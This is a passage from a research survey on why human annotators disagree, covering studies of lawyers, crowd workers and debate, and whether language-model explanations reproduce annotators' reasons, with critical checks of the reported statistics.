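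The lawyers agreed only weakly on which words mattered, with an average kappa of 0.24 and no pair above 0.56. The case descriptions averaged 2,764 words, of which one lawyer highlighted about 485 per pair and the other about 373. Differences in how much surrounding detail the lawyers included would lower kappa even if they had the same facts in mind.

With the lawyers' help, Xu and colleagues drew up a scheme of possible causes. Some concern the text: the law may allow several interpretations, the court's summary may be unclear, or the annotators may lack information about the complaint. Others concern the annotators, who may be careless, have different opinions or backgrounds, or change over time, as the law itself does. Because the lawyers had not written a reason for each highlight, the researchers used measurable features of the cases as stand-ins for several of these causes:

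| Feature of the case or annotation | Average kappa if absent | Average kappa if present |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation missing from the court's database | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Allegation under Article 6, the right to a fair trial | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Judges' vote not unanimous | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Court selected it as a key case | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Lawyers differed in familiarity with the case | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Lawyers predicted different outcomes | 0.23 | 0.34 |

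The clearest result is that the lawyers agreed very little on applicants' secondary allegations, which the court's database often omits and which Xu and colleagues had to recover from the judgments. The lawyers explained that they needed to know which allegations in the complaint were primary. They also found Article 6 too broad because it has several parts, so one lawyer might look for facts about delays and the other for facts about access to a defence lawyer. Agreement was somewhat lower in cases with more paragraphs. Much of the disagreement may therefore have come from an imprecise task rather than rival views of human rights.

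Split votes among the judges had the opposite effect to what the researchers expected. The researchers suggest that a question that once divided the court may have become settled law by the time the lawyers read the case. This is possible, but the study doesn't test it.

The two numbers in the last row may be swapped. Xu and colleagues report that the lawyers agreed more about the relevant facts when they predicted different outcomes, and the lawyers commented that they might select the same facts but interpret them differently. However, Xu and colleagues also write that they coded this feature as 1 when the predictions were the same. If that is right, lawyers who predicted the same outcome highlighted more of the same facts, which is less surprising. The familiarity row has the same problem, but the difference there is negligible.

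The statistical evidence for that row is weak. Xu and colleagues ran seven tests, including one for the number of paragraphs, and only the tests for missing allegations and split votes would pass a threshold adjusted for seven tests. Xu and colleagues also suggest that written explanations would show more than highlights.

### Who was right about a search result

Assessors evaluate search engines by judging whether the pages returned are relevant to a query. Untrained workers often disagree with official assessors, and *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018) examined whether the workers are wrong when they do. It used 24,955 crowd judgements of 4,991 web pages that official assessors had already judged for a public evaluation of search engines. Five workers judged each page on a four-point scale from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant", and selected two or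 three sentences as their rationale.

With judgements reduced to relevant or not relevant, the majority of workers agreed with the official assessor on 79.9% of the pages. The researchers picked 200 of the remaining pages. Two of the researchers first judged each page without knowing the other judgements, then compared their judgements with those of the official assessor and the crowd and agreed on a verdict. They sided with the official assessor in only 51.5% of the cases. They attributed 21.5% to a mistake by the assessor, 20% to legitimate differences in judgement and 7% to other causes.

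In one official judgement, the assessor mistakenly accepted a page for a request seeking the website of the Wilson's Disease Association. The page was not the association's website and didn't include its address. In another case, the assessor seemed not to count home or herbal remedies for a sore throat as "folk remedies". The researchers disagreed with that reading but considered it reasonable.

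The researchers are not a neutral standard either, because they had only a short description of what each search was for. But they had made their judgements independently, and they rejected the official label more often when fewer workers supported it, from 37% of cases when two of the five workers did to 58% when none did.

The rationales helped most with the 1,000 individual crowd judgements of these 200 pages. The researchers agreed with about half, classified 37% as errors, and considered about 6% legitimate differences. In most of the errors, the worker had misunderstood the topic or missed relevant content. For the Wilson's disease query, for example, one worker chose "definitely relevant" and highlighted a description of the disease. The label alone would not have shown that the worker was looking for information about the illness rather than the association's website.

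Rationales also showed that some correct labels were poorly supported. Of the crowd labels that the researchers agreed with, 27% appeared to be right by accident. Some of the workers who gave these labels had copied their rationale from a different page. A study that treats agreement on the label as a sign of sound judgement would miss such cases.

The clearest difference in standards appeared in a search for how to identify a Norway spruce. Four workers highlighted passages that included the same sentences on the tree's height, trunk and orange-brown shoots. Two called the page definitely relevant, one probably relevant and one probably not relevant. The last worker had evidently found the information but, in the researchers' view, thought there was too little of it. The shared highlights and differing labels therefore suggested that the workers had different thresholds for relevance, though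 the last worker might have had some other objection to the page.

A separate comparison supports the idea that thresholds matter. On 370 pages, the workers' majority label matched the official label 78.1% of the time when workers judged one topic at a time, but only 67.3% when they switched between topics. Kutlu and colleagues think workers who switched topics could not form a stable sense of how much relevant content was enough. This comparison is better evidence of causation than a highlight because the researchers changed a possible cause and saw the labels change.

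Highlights were of little use when a worker chose "not relevant", because no sentence can show that a page lacks an answer. The researchers had to guess the worker's reason. One worker highlighted a genuine Sun Tzu quotation, exactly what the search asked for, but labelled the page "definitely not relevant". This looks like a slip, but the worker may have misunderstood the topic or the scale. The official assessors gave no rationales, so their 20% of legitimate differences can't be compared directly with the workers' 6%. Rationales might have shown that some of the assessors' differences were misunderstandings too.

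### Causes inferred from the text alone

Researchers who have only labels can still propose reasons for disagreement by reading the texts. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don’t You Do It Right?*, did this for 2,574 tweets on which five crowd workers had disagreed about whether the tweet was offensive. A linguist assigned each tweet one or more causes, of which the counts below include only the first:

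| Main cause | Tweets | Share | Typical signs in the tweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 1,699 | 66% | Divisive topics, swearing, threats |
| Ambiguity | 503 | 20% | Sarcasm, metaphor, rhetorical questions |
| Missing information | 360 | 14% | Unclear references, incomplete threads |
| Careless annotation | 12 | 0.5% | A plainly harmless tweet labelled offensive |

Subjectivity dominates partly because of the method. Sandri and colleagues inferred "personal bias" when a tweet dealt with a divisive topic, and all the tweets came from collections about Covid-19, a US presidential election or Black Lives Matter. They supposed, for example, that workers who didn't find attacks on Donald Trump offensive were likely to be Biden supporters, but they had no information about the workers' politics. A Trump supporter who thinks politicians should put up with insults would give the same label.

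The tiny share of careless annotation is also hard to interpret. The dataset's creators had excluded unreliable workers, so there may have been few mistakes. But a linguist who sees only the tweet and the votes can recognise a mistake only when no sensible person would choose the label. If a worker misread a sarcastic tweet about the pandemic, the linguist would attribute the disagreement to ambiguity or subjectivity. The crowd workers in Kutlu and colleagues' sample made far more visible errors, but that sample contained only pages on which the crowd majority had contradicted an official assessor.

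A second linguist categorised 200 of the tweets, and the two linguists agreed with a kappa of 0.59. As with the linguists' categories for NLI, this agreement doesn't show that they identified the annotators' actual reasons.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) built the scheme in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* from published studies of toxic comments and other annotation tasks. They group the causes of disagreement under differences between annotators, problems with the comments, unclear instructions and true randomness. A literature survey can't show how common each cause is, but it can suggest causes that researchers might miss in any one dataset, such as workers who misstate where they live and then misunderstand local expressions.

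Zhang and colleagues also distinguish between disagreement that shrinks when annotators get more context, expertise or time and disagreement that remains. This lets researchers test a proposed cause without relying on anyone's account of it. For example, if the two lawyers disagreed because the allegations were unclear, telling them which allegations were primary should bring their highlights closer together. Giving the workers who judged tweets about Trump the rest of the thread should make little difference if they disagreed because of politics.

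## Experiments on asking annotators to explain

Asking annotators to explain their labels may change which labels they choose. An annotator who knows that she will have to give a reason may read more carefully, or choose whichever label is easiest to defend. Researchers who collect explanations usually assume that the request doesn't affect the label, but they can check by giving two groups the same texts and asking only one group for reasons.

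### Judging with and without a rationale

McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, compared three ways of asking crowd workers to judge, on a four-point scale, how relevant 700 web pages were to various searches. In the first, workers gave only a judgement. In the second, they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support it. In the third, one worker gave a judgement with a rationale and four others reviewed it. The researchers collected five judgements per page in each version, 10,500 in total, and paid five cents for each.

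The table reduces the scale to relevant or not relevant and counts a judgement as accurate if it matches the official assessor's. The majority figures come from *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), a longer analysis of the same experiment.

| | Without rationale | With rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single worker | 65% | 80% |
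| Accuracy of the majority of five | 84% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers (kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time per page, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

These gains came from the request alone, since the researchers ignored the rationales when they calculated the figures.

The numbers do not fit together well, however. A kappa of 0.61 means that two workers judging the same page gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. With that much agreement, and each worker right 65% of the time, the majority of five could be right on at most about 78% of the pages, barring very lucky tie-breaks. The column for workers who gave rationales has the same problem. At least one of the measures must be wrong, so the size of the effect is uncertain, although all three are better when workers are asked for rationales.

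The times apply only to workers who judged at least 20 pages. They were 8% of the workers and supplied about half of the judgements. Even they were slower at first when giving rationales, but they caught up with practice.

### More care, or different workers

McDonnell and colleagues suggest that workers think harder when they have to justify a judgement. They also expect less cheating, because inventing a plausible rationale takes about as much effort as doing the task properly.

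The two versions may also have attracted different people. Workers on these platforms choose their tasks, and both versions paid the same, so some workers may have avoided or abandoned the version that looked like more work, as Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge. They checked whether experience explained the difference, using the 43% of judgements that remained after a data loss. Accuracy was higher with rationales among both experienced workers (78.5% against 63%) and inexperienced ones (74.7% against 61.5%). Experience is therefore an unlikely explanation, but careless workers in either group could still have avoided the rationale version. To rule that out, researchers would have to assign workers to a version at random after they accept the job, and count how many leave.

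The effect may also be smaller with more careful annotators. Labelling every page relevant would have given 54% accuracy, so workers who scored 65% had a lot of room to improve. Kutlu and colleagues cite an image-labelling study in which asking for written justifications did not by itself raise accuracy.

If the request does make people more careful, that may help explain why LiveNLI contained so few misreadings.

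Agreement could also rise because workers choose labels they can support with a quote, even when they think another label is right. A worker who thinks that a page contains too little information can't quote what is missing, so she may choose "relevant" instead. Comparing her answer with the official label would not reveal this. Kutlu and colleagues considered asking for rationales only when workers chose a "relevant" label, but worried that workers would then choose "not relevant" to save effort. A hate speech project that requires highlights only for posts labeled hateful gives annotators a similar incentive to label posts normal.

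### How the wording changes the rationale

The instructions also affect which words people highlight, even when the label is fixed. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) gave crowd workers 100 sentences from film reviews and 100 common-sense questions, each with the correct answer, and had three workers mark the important words in each text.

They first varied which workers could take part. When they admitted anyone with an approval rate above 80% on earlier jobs, about 17% of the responses to the common-sense questions had no words marked, although the instructions said that such responses would be rejected. When they raised the threshold to 95%, only about 1.7% of workers submitted empty responses. But some of these workers still marked only the first word of each text, or words that seemed random. A researcher who took those marks at face value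 would mistake carelessness for disagreement about reasons.

Chiang and Lee then picked reliable workers by hand and tried seven sets of instructions. When told to mark a word only if removing it would make them less confident in the answer, workers marked the fewest words, 21% of those in the reviews and 20% in the questions. When the instructions included examples with long highlighted phrases, they marked 45% and 38%. Smaller changes in wording had no consistent effect. Asking for words "critical for predicting" the answer, instead of words that "support" it, produced shorter rationales for the reviews but longer ones for the questions.

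In the reviews, workers also agreed with each other most under the removal instruction. Most of the agreement patterns did not hold for the questions, so the removal instruction does not always raise agreement. Still, two people who highlight different words may differ only in how they understood "important".

The wording of the instructions can also change how plausible a model's attributions seem. For one gradient-based method, agreement with human rationales for the reviews ranged from 0.34 to 0.47 depending on the wording, though the model and its attributions did not change.

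### Letting annotators argue

In McDonnell and colleagues' third version, reviewers saw another worker's judgement and rationale and could change the judgement. The first worker was wrong 22% of the time. Reviewers corrected 82% of these errors and introduced no new ones. One worker had called a page "definitely not relevant" to a search about adopting a dog, but quoted a passage about dogs that needed a new home. The reviewer changed the judgement to "definitely relevant". The rationale helped in this case, but no group reviewed judgements without rationales, so the experiment can't show how many errors reviewers would have caught without them.

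In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) had pairs of workers who disagreed debate their answers in a live chat. In one task, workers decided whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a place. Under the task's rules, for example, a national official lives in her country, but a city official need not live in her city. Accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 points for workers who only read a counterargument written earlier by someone else. The debates took 225 seconds of working time, and reading a counterargument took 14.

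The other task was a word puzzle based on the game Codenames. Workers had to find the word related to a positive clue but to none of the negative ones. Twelve workers raised their accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8% over seven puzzles.

Chen and colleagues report accuracy, not the share of disagreements that ended in agreement, but their accuracy figure for the puzzles implies that almost all of them did. Twelve workers answering seven puzzles gave 84 answers, and 98.8% accuracy means 83 were correct, so at most one worker still had a different answer to one puzzle. This is close to the best case for resolving disagreement through argument, because the researchers designed each puzzle to have a single best answer and paid workers extra for holding it at the end.

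Chen and colleagues used the transcripts to judge why workers had changed their answers. In the task about where people lived, 79% of changes came from being convinced by an argument about the case, 18% from learning something about the rules, and 3% from agreeing on what a concept meant. Agreement on a concept's meaning accounted for 28% of changes in the puzzles, where the rules did not define "related."

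*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) also included a task without clear rules. The 316 workers judged whether product reviews were sarcastic, or whether sentences stated that someone had lived or died in a place. The researchers put workers into groups of three with one dissenter. After two rounds of discussion, each member privately chose a final label or "irresolvable". A disagreement counted as resolved only if every member chose the same label.

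Schaekermann and colleagues do not report the overall share of disagreements resolved, but it must have been around half or more. In an analysis of 136 groups that had started two against one, about half unanimously adopted the original majority's label. The rest either stayed divided or adopted the dissenter's label, and the paper does not separate the two. They take the even split as evidence that their design discouraged people from simply following the majority. This is weak evidence because very few dissenters may have persuaded their groups.

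Groups were less likely to reach agreement when their members attributed the disagreement to subjectivity, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence in the text. When every member blamed subjectivity, the odds of agreement were about a ninth of what they were when nobody did. For each of the other two causes, the fraction was less than a quarter. But workers named these causes after the discussion, when they could already tell whether the others were changing their minds, and failing to agree would have given them a reason to call the question subjective.

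The type of task mattered less than expected. After adjusting for these causes, disagreements about sarcasm were slightly more likely to be resolved than those about people and places, though the difference was not statistically significant.

### What agreement after an argument shows

One might sort disagreements by whether discussion resolves them. One worker wrote, "After rereading, I realize the whole review is a joke", and had presumably missed something the first time. Another wrote, "I think it depends on how people view sarcasm." If two people understand each other's reasons and still disagree, they probably read the text differently or apply different standards.

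Schaekermann and colleagues found some evidence that discussion corrects mistakes. Workers became more accurate on sentences with a known answer after discussing them. Two smaller groups, of 24 and 26 workers, reconsidered their answers without discussion, and the second group also saw how others had voted. Neither group improved detectably.

But people can also give up answers that were right. The workers would get 50 cents for each case in which the whole group chose the expert answer, so a lone dissenter who expected the others to keep their answers gained nothing by disagreeing. In VariErr's second round, which had no such bonus, an annotator gave up a sound reason for the neutral label after reading a colleague's argument. Discussion can also leave mistakes uncorrected. One worker complained that group members had replied with single words, which would hardly help anyone notice an error.

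A better test is to have several groups discuss the same text independently. If they all settle on the same label, whichever label the majority in each group started with, the text or the rules probably support it. If the groups settle on different labels, the outcome depends more on who was in each group. Schaekermann and colleagues had up to 16 groups discuss some of their texts and published the data, so researchers could already run this comparison.

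### Reasons that add no evidence

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested how much a reason can change people's judgments when it contains no new facts about the case. They took 100 common-sense questions, half of them about social situations, and chose one correct and one wrong answer to each. The language model GPT-4o wrote one reason for and one reason against each answer. After reading one or both reasons, people rated how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). One question asked where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The correct answer was "bedroom", and the reason against it was that many people share one.

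The table shows the change in average ratings compared with people who had seen no reasons:

| Answer | Reason for | Reason against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, social questions | −0.26 | −1.39 | −0.75 |
| Correct, general questions | −0.44 | −1.08 | −0.65 |
| Wrong, social questions | +0.47 | −0.49 | +0.05 |
| Wrong, general questions | +0.45 | −0.45 | −0.17 |

Correct answers unexpectedly received lower ratings when presented with an argument for them. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious makes readers wonder whether it is obvious. The drop could also reflect differences between raters, because the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study.

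Comparing the two kinds of reason avoids this problem, since both sets of ratings are new. Raters scored answers between 0.6 and 1.1 points higher when given a reason for them than when given a reason against them. These differences are between groups of raters, so they do not show how many individuals would have changed their minds. But they are large for arguments that only suggest what might be true, and annotators who read each other's explanations could be influenced in the same way.

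### Designing the request

An annotation project should therefore record and lock the label before asking for the reason. Some projects ask for the reason first. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024), annotators highlighted words in five pieces of evidence before deciding whether a claim was true. Highlighting first may make annotators more thorough, but it may also commit them to whichever side has more quotable words.

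An annotator's reason may still be false when the label is locked, as the choice blindness experiments show. Locking the label also doesn't remove the effect of expecting the question, because after the first item annotators know they will be asked to explain. They could label a whole batch before hearing about explanations, but by then they might have forgotten why they chose some of the labels.

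A randomly chosen group should label the same items without giving reasons. If its labels have the same distribution as those from annotators who explained their choices, asking for explanations probably had little effect. If its labels vary more, a second round without explanations would help show whether the extra variation comes from slips or from stable views that are hard to put into words.

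Annotators should be free to change their minds after seeing other people's reasons, but the project should keep both the original and revised labels and reasons, and note what the annotator read in between. It should record changes of reason even when the label stays the same. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) had the same annotators judge hypotheses against a written premise and against an image. The researchers compared 850 pairs of explanations from items where the pattern of disagreement differed between the two versions. In 391 pairs, the label stayed the same and the researchers could tell whether the reason had changed. The reason had changed in 157 of these pairs (40%).

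## Language models as a source of reasons for human disagreement

Collecting explanations from annotators is slow. Language models can write them much more cheaply, so researchers have tested whether model-written explanations can replace the annotators' own. Most of these tests check whether the models' explanations help predict how annotators' votes divide. Few compare the explanations with those annotators give, which is harder to measure.

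### GPT-3 and LiveNLI

Jiang and colleagues ran an early test on LiveNLI with a version of GPT-3, the best model they had access to. They showed it 11 items with human explanations, then had it predict which labels people would choose for other items and explain each label. One researcher judged 138 of its explanations, covering 35 items. About three quarters described the sentences plausibly and 81% supported the label they came with, but only about 60% did both. More than half merely restated the sentences. Explanations for contradiction were the weakest. Some showed only that the hypothesis might not be true, which is a reason to choose neutral.

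The explanations also lacked the range of human reasons. For the item about George Stephanopoulos, the two explanations that Jiang and colleagues quote are both about whether "most pundits" amounts to a large following. Neither addresses whether his stance on air strikes caused that following, which several annotators had questioned. The 60% figure is weak evidence about current models, since it comes from one judge, a small sample and an obsolete system. Later studies mostly did not examine the range of reasons.

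### Predicting a hundred votes from four explanations

Beiduo Chen has led a series of studies on whether explanations help a model predict the votes of a large group. In *Seeing the Big through the Small*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 341 items that each had 100 votes, collected by Nie and colleagues, and exactly four explanations in VariErr. They gave each item to two language models, Llama 3 and Mixtral, as a multiple-choice question. They turned the models' scores for the three options into a distribution, averaging over different orders of the options because models tend to favour the first. Then they added the four human explanations to the prompt, first without the annotators' labels and then with them, in the form "so I choose neutral".

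They compared the models' distributions with the hundred votes using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the share of people who chose label $k$ and $q_k$ is the model's probability for it. KL divergence is the cross-entropy minus the lowest cross-entropy that any prediction could achieve, so a perfect match scores 0. For the river post, the nearly certain model scores 1.55 − 0.64 = 0.91, and the model that allowed for the dissenter scores 0.69 − 0.64 = 0.05.

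Without explanations, Llama 3 had an average divergence of 0.259. The four explanations alone barely changed this (0.255), and adding the labels lowered it to 0.235. Mixtral improved more when it received the explanations one at a time, with its divergence falling from 0.433 to 0.339, and then to 0.245 with the labels. Chen and colleagues did not test the labels without the explanations, so some of the improvement may come from telling the model which labels four people had chosen.

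KL divergence also favors hedged predictions, because it grows without limit as the predicted probability of a label that somebody chose approaches zero. A prediction that gives every label one third on every item therefore scores 0.364, which is better than the 1.242 scored by the five original human votes in MNLI. Llama 3's predictions were clustered near one third for each label.

Chen and colleagues noticed that very different predictions could have similar divergences, so they added distance correlation, which measures whether items that differ in their human votes also differ in the model's predictions. The even split scores 0. With labelled explanations, Llama 3's score rose from 0.689 to 0.809. The five original votes alone score 0.795, so on this measure a large model with four expert explanations was only slightly better than five crowd workers.

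### Replacing the human explanations

*A Rose by Any Other Name* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with explanations that the models wrote themselves. In one version, the prompt contained one explanation for each of the three labels. In the other, the researchers selected explanations to match the labels chosen by VariErr's annotators. If three annotators had chosen entailment and one neutral, the prompt contained three explanations for entailment and one for neutral.

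| Added to the prompt | KL divergence, Llama 3 | KL divergence, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.259 | 0.265 |
| One model-written explanation per label | 0.295 | 0.252 |
| Human explanations with their labels | 0.238 | 0.187 |
| Model-written explanations matched to the human labels | 0.234 | 0.192 |

The model-written explanations worked as well as the human ones only when people had already supplied the votes. Without those votes, they helped GPT-4o slightly and made Llama 3 worse.

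The content of the explanations did matter. When Chen and colleagues replaced them with explanations written for the same label but a different item, predictions became clearly worse. This shows that irrelevant text does harm, perhaps by confusing the model, but not that the relevant explanations contained the annotators' reasons.

Another result suggests that explanations don't need to be good to help predict the votes. One person read 1,581 of Llama 3's explanations for 100 items and rejected those that misdescribed the sentences or added nothing relevant in support of a reasonable label. The researchers then replaced most of the human explanations with either accepted or rejected ones. The divergence was 0.240 to 0.241 with accepted explanations and 0.237 to 0.239 with rejected ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rejected explanations helped because they were more varied. Alternatively,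 the model may have mostly followed the labels and been insensitive to the quality of the arguments. In either case, accurate predictions of the votes are weak evidence that the explanations are sound.

### Reasons taken from reasoning text

In these experiments, the models wrote explanations for labels they were given. Many newer models write out their reasoning before answering, and this reasoning often covers several answers. One question is how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and redeeming themselves. The model DeepSeek R1 gave reasons for "relieved", "accomplished" and "proud" before choosing "accomplished".

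In *Threading the Needle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) extracted such passages as reasons for and against each answer. A language model first listed the reasons, but it sometimes paraphrased or invented them, so the researchers replaced each one with the most similar clause in the original text. A smaller model was then given these reasons and ranked the possible answers.

They scored the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. They argue that rankings are more stable than exact vote shares. When four groups of annotators labelled the same 15 items, only 2.2% of comparisons between groups gave identical shares, but 43.3% gave the same ranking.

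On VariErr, tau was 0.50 without explanations, about 0.61 with the best reasons from the reasoning text, and 0.74 with the human explanations. The human explanations came with the labels their writers had chosen, which may partly explain the higher tau. Reasons for an answer helped more than reasons against it, which were often vague.

*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tests more directly what the reasoning text contributes. The researchers had each of seven models answer using reasoning written by each of the seven. On the MNLI items, the choice of reasoning text accounted for 99% of the variance in accuracy. It accounted for only 8.7% of the variance in how closely the probabilities matched the hundred votes, while the choice of answering model accounted for 83%.

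The first figure is unsurprising, since reasoning text usually ends by stating an answer. The second means that it hardly mattered which model wrote the reasoning, though almost any model's reasoning brought the probabilities somewhat closer to the votes. If the texts had differed in how well they captured people's reasons, and the models had used those reasons to estimate the votes, the choice of text should have mattered more.

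### Arguing for every label

In the first round of EVADE, the automated version of VariErr's procedure, Zuo and colleagues had four models write every distinct explanation they could for each of the three labels on VariErr's 500 items. The prompt allowed the models to decline if a label had no reasonable justification, but they almost never did. Three of the models argued for all three labels on nearly every item, whereas VariErr's four annotators together had justified an average of 1.76 labels per item.

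In the second round, each model scored its own explanations from 0 to 1 for how well they supported their labels. It did this in three ways: seeing one explanation at a time, all its own explanations for the item, or the explanations from all four models (about 42 per item).

| Model | Explanations written | Labels justified per item | Average score, one at a time | With its own others | With all models' |
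|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 8,845 | 3.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 4,022 | 3.00 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 4,047 | 2.87 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 3,920 | 3.00 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Scores fell in every case when the prompts included competing explanations. Zuo and colleagues think the models were overconfident when the prompts gave only one side. The small models may also have handled the longer prompts poorly.

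A label counted as an error if all its explanations scored below a threshold. The researchers set each model's threshold partly by how well the remaining labels matched the hundred votes and the labels that VariErr's annotators had validated, so the filter still depended on human judgements. Even so, in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and method, the filter kept between 2.15 and 2.99 labels per item, compared with 1.50 after the annotators had reviewed their own work.

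When the models ranked VariErr's labels by how likely each label was to be an error, their average precision ranged from 13.6 to 26.8. A random order scored 14.7, and ranking by the annotators' vote counts scored 40.8.

Zuo and colleagues also trained two small classifiers on VariErr without the labels that the models had flagged. They scored the classifiers with F1, which here measures how well the top label matches the crowd's, and with KL divergence. F1 improved in all 24 comparisons, rising from 0.625 to 0.676 in the best case for RoBERTa. Removing the errors that the annotators themselves had identified instead lowered RoBERTa's F1 to 0.613. But KL divergence improved in only one of the 24 comparisons. The classifiers became better at predicting the most popular label and mostly worse at predicting how people divide. This would happen if the models had flagged unpopular labels, whether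 or not those labels were mistakes.

The KL figures are also hard to interpret. When Zuo and colleagues trained the same classifiers on the models' unfiltered labels, which split practically every item evenly three ways, the divergence was about 0.12, compared with 0.17 for the human labels. The unfiltered labels contain almost no information, but they score better on this measure because they almost never favor one answer.

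### What newer models add

Models from 2026 are fairly good at recognising texts that people disagree about. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with a held-out human coder. Average agreement was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because no single answer can match coders who disagree. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models answering questions about court opinions chose "unknown" or "hard to say" more often when the three human annotators had disagreed.

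Predicting how people will disagree is harder. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) found that Gemini 3 wrote longer reasoning about items on which people's judgements varied more, with a correlation of 0.50. But even the pooled judgements of all the models tested differed more from people's judgements than people's judgements differed from each other. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites Ni and colleagues (2026), who found that language models generally had difficulty predicting human disagreement across several tasks.

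The 2025 Learning with Disagreements shared task, a competition in which 15 teams submitted predictions for common datasets, included VariErr's first-round labels. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report that two systems tied for first place at predicting the distribution of those labels. One had a language model write 128 explanations per item, grouped those that implied one another, and measured how widely the explanations were spread across the groups. Its designers reasoned that explanations for different labels of an ambiguous item will not imply one another. Because this system relies on how varied the explanations are, it can succeed even if no annotator had any of them in mind. The other winner was a much smaller classifier that learned from individual annotators' labels and background.

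Leonardelli and colleagues conclude that explanations consistently improved results on the two datasets that had them. But an annotator's explanation of a test item would often reveal her label, so the gain is informative only where systems used explanations of other items or generated their own. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show whether systems could predict the views of new annotators.

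A stricter test is whether a model can reproduce one annotator's reason for one item. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen and colleagues trained models to imitate each of VariErr's four annotators. A separate language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, then compared each imitation with what the four annotators had written about that item and picked the closest. It picked the intended annotator 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Groups of imitations were much easier to attribute, so the models had learned the annotators' general habits. Some failures were inevitable because annotators often write nearly the same thing about an item, which would make even a perfect imitation hard to attribute.

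In one example from Chen and colleagues, an imitation of an annotator's explanation comes close to the original but misses its point. The premise is "I guess history repeats itself, Jane", and the hypothesis is "I truly think the prior situation shows history repeats itself." The annotator objected that the premise doesn't specify what shows that history repeats itself. The objection in the imitation is that the premise doesn't mention what the speaker truly thinks. Chen and colleagues count this as closer to the annotator's reasoning than an earlier version, which is fair because both objections are about missing information, though the information differs.

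Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026), in *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, also generated explanations for VariErr's individual annotators. The average similarity in meaning between these and the annotators' real explanations was 0.51 to 0.53. They also report that label prediction improved from 70.5 to above 92 on a 100-point scale. However, they trained one of their two explanation models on prompts that included the annotators' actual labels, so it is unclear how much of that model's improvement came from the explanations.

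### The same votes for other reasons

A model can match the distribution of votes perfectly and still be wrong about why people disagree. For example, it might attribute the neutral votes on the item about Sir James to the possibility that a nod is mere politeness. But those annotators may only have wanted more certainty before choosing entailment, which would fit the votes equally well.

Researchers could separate these two reasons by telling new annotators to choose entailment whenever the hypothesis is probably true. This instruction should change the labels of people who would otherwise require certainty, but not of those who see the nod as politeness. A lower KL divergence cannot replace this kind of test. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of systems that model disagreement, notes that the systems' explanations are typically not validated against annotators' behaviour.

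A model's explanation for a label is evidence that somebody holds that view only if the model would be less likely to write it when nobody does. Three of Zuo and colleagues' models wrote explanations for practically every label of every item, so the existence of an explanation from them is almost no evidence that anyone holds the view. Their validity scores might be some evidence, but those scores were not much better than chance at picking out VariErr's errors.

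### Readings that four annotators miss

Zuo and colleagues regard the models' broader coverage as an advantage, and a small group of annotators does miss a lot. If 10% of people would choose a particular label, the chance that none of four annotators chooses it is $0.9^4$, or about 66%. For example, the argument for entailment on the item about the museum's wax models appeared only in LiveNLI. A model asked to argue for entailment could well have suggested it immediately.

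Such discoveries are hard to distinguish from arguments that nobody would make. A model that argues for every label justifies 1,500 of them, but VariErr's annotators stood by 749. Some of the rest may reflect sound readings that the four annotators missed. The hundred votes per item can show which of those labels have real support, but not whether the people who chose them share the model's reason.

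Model-written explanations are therefore more useful as hypotheses than as substitutes for people's reasons. Each explanation can be tested by turning it into a prediction about new annotators who haven't seen it. If people choose entailment for the wax models because museums draw crowds, fewer should do so when the premise says that the collection is private. This would be better than showing annotators the explanation and asking whether it makes sense, which would test only whether it is defensible. Palta and colleagues also found that reading an argument can change how plausible an answer seems.

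## Error analysis that compares model and human reasons

When a classifier mislabels a post, researchers can compare the words that an attribution method marks as important with the words that annotators highlighted. The comparison may suggest why the classifier went wrong, but like a model-written explanation of human disagreement, it is only a hypothesis until someone tests it. Examining a model's mistakes to find their causes is called error analysis. With human rationales available, it can proceed in six steps:

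1. Collect texts on which the prediction differs from the reference label, and a sample on which it matches.
2. Check the reference labels.
3. Compute an explanation for each prediction.
4. Compare the explanation with the human rationale.
5. Form a hypothesis about the cause of the errors.
6. Edit the texts to remove or add the suspected cause, and see whether the predictions change.

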